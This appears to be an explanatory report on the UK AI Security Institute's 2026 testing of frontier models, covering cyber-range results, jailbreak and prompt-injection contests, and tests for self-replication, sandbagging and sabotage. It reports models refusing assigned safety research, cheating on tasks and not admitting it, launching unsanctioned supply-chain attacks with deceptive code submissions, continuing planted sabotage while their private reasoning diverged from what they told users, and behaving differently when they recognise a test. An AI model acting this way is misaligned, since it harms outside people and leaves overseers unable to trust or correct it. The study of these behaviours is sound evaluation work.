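Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it got past the obstacles that usually stopped it. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The averages don't show what the obstacles were. AISI acknowledged this limitation when it later compared open-weight models on the same range, where a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it loses track of a long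 plan.

The results improved within weeks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, in two of ten attempts by the institute's first report and three by its report in May. By then the institute had also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the improvement. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, with nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them by chance nearly one time in five.

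The second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish it, but the newer checkpoint did so in three of ten attempts. The earlier failure was little evidence of how the model would perform against industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The institute's estimate of the frontier therefore changed because of an update to a model it had already tested.

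By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder. In a joint British and American test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. NIST noted that four publicly available closed models had solved the range by then, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

The Last Ones was becoming too easy, and it lacked many of the protections a real company has. It had no defenders, and models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also planted weaknesses that led to the goal, so a model that kept looking could expect to find a way through, unlike an attacker on a real network. In April the institute predicted that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the best models, and began to build harder ones in consultation with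 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency.

### Zero Energy

The institute and the American security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy over five months, and the NCSC helped to review its security. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three parts, for general business, system management and research, and each manages its own user accounts. Staff sign in through a central system, administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Software on the machines monitors for attacks and blocks them.

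A model started on a machine connected to the network, with no password for any account, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. The designers did not plant a route to this goal. The model had to submit the stored form of the main administrator's password as proof, so the institute could score the result automatically, as in a capture-the-flag task. The institute told the models the goal and gave no hints, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, and separately monitored them to keep them within the test. The range had no internet connection.

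GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty. Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones, so its failure confirms that the new range was much harder.

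The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The median for the older GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429.

The institute was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. This probably reflects both a real advance and a difference in the tests. On The Last Ones, a model could exploit weaknesses that the designers had left for it, so it had less reason to do original research.

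Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The institute has raised its forecasts of progress throughout the year and still set them too low. Two models already solve Zero Energy every time, so it has the same weakness as earlier tests and can distinguish those models only by speed and cost.

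The two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Mythos Preview have not faced the same test. The institute tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones but has published no Zero Energy result for any Anthropic model. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless wrote that the results reveal the OpenAI models to be "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The OpenAI models may well be better, since they are newer and Zero Energy is a harder range. The institute says it will run Zero Energy with models from other companies.

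### Why press reports give different times

Many reports gave the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra needs about five hours to solve Zero Energy. An agency story in The Jakarta Post gave only one time, "just over five hours". Anews (2026) and Constantin (2026) also put five hours in their headlines, *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

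The five-hour figure comes from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 15.4 hours in the technical report is the median. Both figures are correct, but the median is a better guide to how long the model usually takes. Engadget gave both, as did Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026), a Hungarian report, although it called the 15.4 hours an average. A few very slow runs could raise an average well above the median.

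The Zero Energy hours also can't be compared with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones. They measure how long a run lasted, which depends partly on how quickly OpenAI's computers produce text, whereas the 20 hours are an estimate of how long a person would have to work.

Mathur also wrongly describes Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger controls added. The institute used that description for The Last Ones and intended Zero Energy as a contrast.

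### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do without them. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections, and OpenAI requires customers to pass a separate check before using it for cyber security work, according to Qubit.

The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. The median run lasted 15 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days with GPT-6 Astra, which would give a competent team time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. The institute did not test whether either model could stay hidden, and the set-up gave the models no reason to try.

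The institute had also turned off a group of Windows features, including Credential Guard, which makes stored passwords harder to steal, because they did not work well on a network made up entirely of simulated machines. The models' goal was to obtain an administrator's stored password, so this may have helped them a good deal, although no one has measured how much. The systems were missing security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, so the models could have used flaws that an up-to-date company would have fixed.

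The most awkward fault was a wrong router setting, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no login details. Mathur quotes the institute as saying that they began "from a position of assumed compromise", as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. The test therefore provides good evidence about what the models can do once they are inside a network, but little about whether they could get in. The institute plans to separate the parts of the network better in the next version, and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

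Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up, and no human steered them. The institute thinks that better software around the models or a larger budget could have improved the results. The simulated company also had no old, forgotten systems, which are often the easiest way into a real company.

Zero Energy was also small and kept everything on its own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It had no real users whose mistakes an attacker could exploit or who might report something strange. A model's success there doesn't directly show how often it would succeed against real companies. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

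Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, still concluded that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He said the test network was probably better protected than many real ones, but warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. His estimate goes beyond the test because it also relies on what the NCSC sees of companies' everyday security. Even so, the claim is modest, since it only requires models to get into some of the worst-protected companies.

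Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models was real. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how GPT-6 Astra found and exploited flaws in widely used software and mobile systems that were unknown to their makers and that Sol had missed. OpenAI had also rated the Astra models "Critical", the level at which a model can devise and carry out new attacks on protected targets without help, and Anews reports that the institute said its findings supported that rating for both models. The institute's support is useful because the rating otherwise depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but it comes from one network with nobody watching it.

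Haigh expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, based on the institute's estimate of how far they trail the best closed models. He put the gap at four to six months, while AISI had published a range of four to seven. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. The institute had warned that its estimate might not hold for sudden jumps like those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's result in July suggests that the estimate might hold, since its average of 17 steps on The Last Ones was close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

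### Which models were unreleased when tested?

The institute's results mix models that nobody outside the developer could use with models already on sale.

| Model | Result on the ranges | Status when the institute tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones: 16 of 32 steps on average | Public by the April 2026 comparison |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 attempts | Before its limited release |
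| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones: 6 of 10; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 | Model already in limited release |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The Last Ones: close to the end | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones: 1 of 10 | Probably before its weights were public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: none | Probably already released |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs | Probably after release began |
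| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 runs | Pre-release version, according to OpenAI |

In May 2026 AISI described its first work on Mythos Preview as "pre-deployment testing", but did not use the phrase for GPT-5.5. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared around 23 July. Kimi K3's developer had announced that it would release the weights at the end of the month.

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as Henry de Zoete told MPs, but those tests probably did not include the Zero Energy runs. These most likely took place in the autumn, when customers already had the model. The institute began its harder ranges after the April results and spent five months on the Zero Energy range, while OpenAI started to release the model to selected organisations on 3 September, with wider access to follow within days. Earlier runs are even less likely because the institute paused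 its riskiest cyber tests in the summer, after agents in one of them had acted against real organisations.

GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November, about two weeks before the results appeared. If the runs used the pre-release version that OpenAI mentioned, the institute probably knew before the release that the model could take over its hardest network.

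## How well have models' safeguards held up against the institute's testers?

The institute's testers have broken through the safeguards of every model they have tested, but the best-defended models now take them hours instead of minutes. Most of the improvement is in protection against biological misuse, and it varies a lot between developers. The Zero Energy results don't measure safeguard strength, because the models' safeguards were off. Since 2025 the institute has run some safeguard tests in rounds, and the developer fixes faults between them.

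### What the testers measure

The testers begin with requests that a developer has said its model must refuse. They record whether they can get answers, how much expert time this takes, and whether one jailbreak works across the whole set. They also compare the answers with those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Simple jailbreaks worked on nearly all the harmful questions in the institute's 2024 tests, and by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Pass-or-fail results could no longer show which model was hardest to break or whether a repair had helped, so the main figure in the institute's published results became the number of hours experts needed to break a model's safeguards.

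A long search for a working attack costs a real attacker more and usually triggers more blocked requests, which the developer may notice. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

But the figure depends on who is attacking. The institute's testers are specialists who often have inside information about the safeguards, which shortens their search. They also learn from one test to the next, so a model tested in 2026 faces better attackers than one tested in 2024. The figure covers only the first discovery of a jailbreak, not its use by others once it has been shared.

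In February 2025 UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards, and in May it published an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A developer making one would need evidence of how much effort an attack takes.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known result, from its *Trends Report* of December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked across requests for help with biological misuse. On the second, an expert took more than seven hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI puts the increase in time at about 40 times.

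The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only two tests and is sensitive to the shorter one. If the expert had taken 20 minutes instead of 10 to find the public weakness, the ratio would have been about 20. The institute did not name the systems or say that one company made both, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between developers rather than progress over six months. It also did not say whether either system was unreleased when tested. The institute acknowledged that a model's willingness to answer is an incomplete measure of danger, because an answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

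Still, the layers of protection that several companies had added in the meantime are a convincing explanation for the improvement. The companies trained models differently, monitored conversations as they happened, and put more effort into finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. These layers often protect only one subject. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave an example in which biological requests took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes.

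Biology may be easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. Hacking requests are harder to filter, since security staff and criminals often want the same information. AISI found that even within a protected subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

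More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it.

### Two public contests

The resistance scores in that comparison came from a public contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan AI, an American security company. The institute sponsored the contest together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers without knowing which model they were facing. Several of the models were unreleased at the time. Prizes totaled $171,800.

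*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan AI and the institute, describes a competition in which participants tried to make AI agents break the rules they had been given in 44 simulated jobs. For example, an agent might handle medical records, and a participant would succeed by making it disclose another patient's file. Automated judges scored the attempts, and the British and American institutes provided human experts for appeals.

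Contest participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once for every type of bad behaviour tested. The most successful attacks were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. These succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation.

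The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. The researchers calculated their rate per user session, which could presumably include several attempts. Neither figure predicts how often an ordinary customer would see an agent misbehave, since everyone in the contest was trying to make one do so.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, so a single attack could affect products from several companies.

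A later Gray Swan contest produced lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported 8,648 successful attacks in 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Participants broke all 13, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need eight attempts for an even chance of breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once, and 139 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two contests used different scenarios and scoring, so the lower rates are not good evidence that agents in general became safer. The differences between models are more informative because they come from a single contest. Gray Swan gave the institute the full data.

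### Repeated rounds with the developer

In 2024 a safeguard test was close to a one-time inspection. The institute received a nearly finished model, attacked it for a short time and reported what it found. The developer could fix a flaw before launch, but the testers might never learn whether the fix worked.

From May 2025, the institute's testers examined the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both then unreleased, in repeated rounds. By GPT-5's release in August, they had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, the company changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters. It also closed gaps that had let harmful material into or out of the product without being checked by a filter. OpenAI did not say whether it had fixed every fault in the reports.

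Separately from the institute's work, OpenAI's biological safeguard testing totaled more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. VentureBeat reported that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent.

According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak that got past all of them, and they set off many automatic warnings while doing so. An attacker outside the institute would probably have lost their account before finding it. OpenAI published this finding without saying how many hours the testers spent in the first and last rounds.

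Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the British and American bodies tested several versions of its safeguard filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary for a law firm, that the findings led Anthropic to change the system's architecture and improve particular filters. The findings also informed how the company monitors for attacks and responds to them.

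Working this way lets the developer fix problems early. It also lets the testers see whether their reports made a difference and learn how the strongest defences work, which they could not learn from a product on sale. AISI says the purpose is to help governments understand AI's risks as well as to help developers secure their systems. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before release.

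Helping to strengthen safeguards makes the institute less independent, because when it spends months on a safeguard and then says it has improved, it is also judging its own advice. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, since neither it nor the developer publishes the full list of faults. Better safeguards seem worth this loss of independence, but a published record of how long each round took would make the institute's judgement easier to trust.

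The institute's largest claim about vulnerabilities is also hard to check. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's account covers more than a dozen of them, so many of the rest presumably came from Anthropic's systems. Beaumont did not say how serious they were or how many the companies had fixed. In its annual report, the science department credited the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models and securing access agreements with the major developers, but the permanent secretary's statement in that report does not give the number of vulnerabilities found (DSIT, 2026).

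Beaumont also wrote that the Gray Swan contest had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That is the number of successful attacks, many of which exploited the same weakness in slightly different words, so a developer would probably have far fewer separate faults to repair.

### The newest safeguards

In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers published results for a new version of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none had found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. The classifiers refused only 0.05% of real requests and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the system the researchers compared them with. A developer is more likely to keep a filter running if it is cheap to run and rarely bothers customers.

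This was Anthropic's own test, and a jailbreak that worked fully on seven of the eight questions would not have counted as a success. The 1,700 hours are the total for the whole exercise, so they can't be compared with the seven hours one of the institute's experts needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

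The following month UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes the time to breach harder to interpret, because experts may spend weeks building such a tool and then very little time using it on each model. A short time could therefore mean either a weak safeguard or a good tool. Developers can also use the technique to look for faults before anyone else does.

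OpenAI's safeguards against hacking did worse in spring 2026 than its biological safeguards had by the end of the previous summer. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch reported that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. The public therefore had access to GPT-5.5 before the institute could confirm that the repairs worked. It is unclear whether the institute developed the jailbreak before the model's release.

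In the New York Times article that The Star carried in May, Davies described a breach of OpenAI's newest chatbot that also took about six hours. This was almost certainly the same test. The reporter watched his team persuade an unnamed chatbot, which had at first refused, to give instructions for making a biological weapon.

There is no comparable result for the later Astra models, and by late October the institute's blog listed no test of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

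Evidence about Google DeepMind is even more limited. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini, but did not say which version was tested or how long it took. The 8.5% figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from a public contest about agents, so it is weak evidence about how well Google protects its models against requests for weapons advice. Google and the institute do not seem to have published an account of repeated testing like those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

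### Does a safeguard help if testers always break it?

A sceptic could conclude from these results that safeguards don't work. The institute's testers have got past them every time, and an attacker planning a serious crime would willingly spend seven hours doing the same. A well-funded group could also hire people as skilled as the testers.

AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse, but doesn't claim they will prevent all of it. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies' models have today will eventually be cheap and widely available. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay malicious users from gaining easy access to it. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can prepare and defenders can use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses first.

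Fixing jailbreaks quickly strengthens the argument, because attackers have to start again after each fix and each new search risks a ban. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Speed mattered because the product was already on sale when the American testers attacked it. In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far the software industry's practice of reporting flaws privately could work for AI safeguards.

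A safeguard that takes a day to break will not stop determined experts. But most people who might misuse a model are not experts. They can use a public trick that works in minutes, whereas a safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break will probably stop them, at least until someone publishes the method.

The reply fails for open-weight models. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the model's refusals and turn off any filter around it, and the developer can't fix copies it doesn't control. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed systems. Once an open-weight model matches an ability that a closed model's safeguards restrict, those safeguards no longer delay anyone who can run the open-weight model. In hacking, open-weight models have recently caught up in only months.

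## How does the institute test whether models act beyond their instructions?

The institute measures whether models have the skills to escape human control, and uses simulated workplaces and networks to see how they behave unprompted. The skills have improved quickly, though only in controlled settings. In the simulations, the institute found no unprompted sabotage by several Claude models, but GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outsiders' software in 29.2% of runs. Many models can recognise a test, so good behaviour during one is harder to interpret than bad behaviour.

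### Skills for escaping control

To spread beyond its developer's control, a model would have to obtain its own weights, get money and computers, install a working copy and keep it running while people tried to shut it down. In spring 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for these abilities. The institute reported in its *Trends Report* that December that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests was over 60%, up from under 5% two years earlier.

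A score of 60% on the self-replication tests does not mean a model could copy itself in six attempts out of ten, because it would have to succeed at every stage in turn. Outside the test, it would also face companies that check their customers' identities and security staff who look for intruders. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute had seen early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The institute still thought developers and governments should start tracking these abilities.

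By late 2025 many models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from about 5% in 2023. A model would need that kind of persistence to carry out a long plan. In March 2026 the institute added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of the sealed-off environment it runs in.

All these scores are reliable only if the model is trying. A model that did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would look safer than it was. In December 2025 the institute published an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade its monitors in these tests, so they are evidence that it can do this but not that it tends to.

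Capability tests can also show whether a model breaks rules, because a model that is stuck on a task may do so to finish it. The institute defines cheating as any action towards the task's goal that is out of scope or expressly forbidden. Among the models whose cheating it reported in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often failed to admit the cheating afterwards and described it as wrong less than half the time.

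### The simulated workplace

The pre-release reports of 2024 included no tests of unprompted behaviour. By November 2025 the institute was running such tests on an unreleased model, though it may have run some earlier without publishing the results.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and of two models already on sale, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was given safety research to do, such as adjusting the behaviour or autonomy of a future model. It could have sabotaged the work, for example by hiding a bug in a monitoring system or corrupting a future model's training data. The institute built the simulation on Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic in which a second model simulates the tested model's environment. The second model writes plausible results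 for the tested model's commands, so nothing happens on a real system.

None of the three models sabotaged the research, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused particular tasks, giving reasons such as concern about the direction of the research or about taking part in their own training. Open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage because the people in charge know about it and can give the work to someone else. It would still be a problem for a company that relied on such a model for its safety research.

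The institute repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 297 scenarios, some involving research that threatened the tested model's continued operation. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already public. The institute again found no unprompted sabotage, and the two unreleased models almost never refused.

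The results were more concerning in a second test, in which the researchers had another model write the start of a sabotage attempt, then presented it to the tested model as the tested model's own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the institute could not explain why.

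This second test is weaker evidence about what a model would do by itself, since a model may carry on in the direction of the text it receives. The situation could still arise in a company where one model takes over a project from another, and the developer would then want the second model to report the sabotage.

### The supply-chain simulation

In 2026, agents in cyber tests run by the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real organisations, and the institute based its next behaviour test on those cases. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a hard hacking exercise would attack someone outside it. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that the target uses, often by deceiving the volunteer who maintains it.

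The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. A model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the environment by writing every reply the tested model received. Most scenarios began with a compaction message, a summary of the tested model's earlier work. In one scenario, the tested model had to read a file on a server that checks firmware updates. Its instructions listed two permitted sections of the network, and the summary recorded more than 19 hours of failed attempts. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

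In a typical attack, GPT-6 Astra noticed that the target seemed to use a real piece of open-source software. It researched the maintainer, wrote malicious code, bypassed the checks on creating a new account, and submitted the code with a misleading description. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Nothing in the instructions had suggested such an attack.

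*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The institute counted every attempt to deliver malicious code, including those the simulated maintainer blocked, although the article describes them all as completed attacks. The true rates could be higher, because many runs ended while the model was still struggling to open an account. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios.

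The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" fits a follow-up test rather than the main runs, where the instructions listed what was in scope but did not say that everything else was forbidden. For the follow-up, the researchers added a sentence forbidding everything else and reran the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer instructions would therefore prevent most of this behaviour, but a test operator couldn't rely on them alone.

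In those ten scenarios GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. Astra always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written the reply.

The 29.2% figure is limited evidence about ordinary use because the researchers chose scenarios likely to produce the behaviour and switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of it. Help Net Security reports that the institute tested the model before its public release, but the final runs may have come after the release began. The institute supplied results from an earlier version of the test for OpenAI's system card, then made the simulation more realistic.

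OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked that company during an evaluation. A model could learn to avoid one familiar kind of overreach and still commit another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's result is useful evidence of improvement on one kind of task, but the institute's result casts doubt on the company's broader claim that GPT-6 Astra is its most aligned model.

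Later in the autumn, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on eight models, again with the cyber filters off, and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. All eight models were on general or limited release by the time the results appeared.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
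|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had rates of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong or out of scope, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it thought the attack wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's priorities might go ahead, and the rising rates from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra are consistent with that. The table also shows that by the time of this test the institute had obtained Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld at launch.

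A model's answers about an attack do not reliably predict whether it will carry one out. In a simulated replay of one of the July runs, the researchers added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. As they did, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked, that the attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack in every run.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that infers it is probably being tested can distort the result in either direction. It may attack a simulated target because it infers that nobody will get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave unusually well, which is worse for safety testing because a model that would misbehave in real use could pass.

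Suppose, in an invented example, that a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test. If it never suspected it was being tested, its true rate of misbehaviour is unlikely to be above 3%. But if it recognised the test in 90 runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other ten are informative, and they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

In 2025 the institute studied how models can tell that they are being tested. Its researchers took summaries of real tasks that staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran them through the simulated workplace, and asked models to distinguish the resulting transcripts from real ones. The models could not do so reliably, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. They could still pick out the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, which suggests that they recognised the test by the subject of the tasks.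 In April 2026 every model the institute tested could pick out the sabotage scenarios. Models can recognise a test more easily when asked to look for one than in the middle of a job, so these results probably overstate how often the models were suspicious while they worked.

To measure suspicion during the work, testers search the model's chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have made some of its attacks, which were outside its instructions, because it believed that nothing was real. Souly and colleagues still considered the attacks worrying, since the model often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. Some of its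 evidence was also wrong. For example, it once decided that a file's digital fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the normal 64.

The low rates for newer Claude models may instead understate the risk. Mythos 5, which attacked most, raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Anthropic's later models attacked rarely or never and suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, partly because Mythos 5 had said in July that real people were simulated.

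Searching the chain of thought works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, in a form that testers can find. The institute's software missed some of GPT-6 Astra's remarks because the model's reasoning read so differently from its predecessors', and the researchers had to examine each message separately. Transformer reported that the institute also found GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any reasoning, solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, which was about ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could recognise a test without leaving a trace in its transcript.

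## What went wrong in the cyber tests of July 2026, and what changed?

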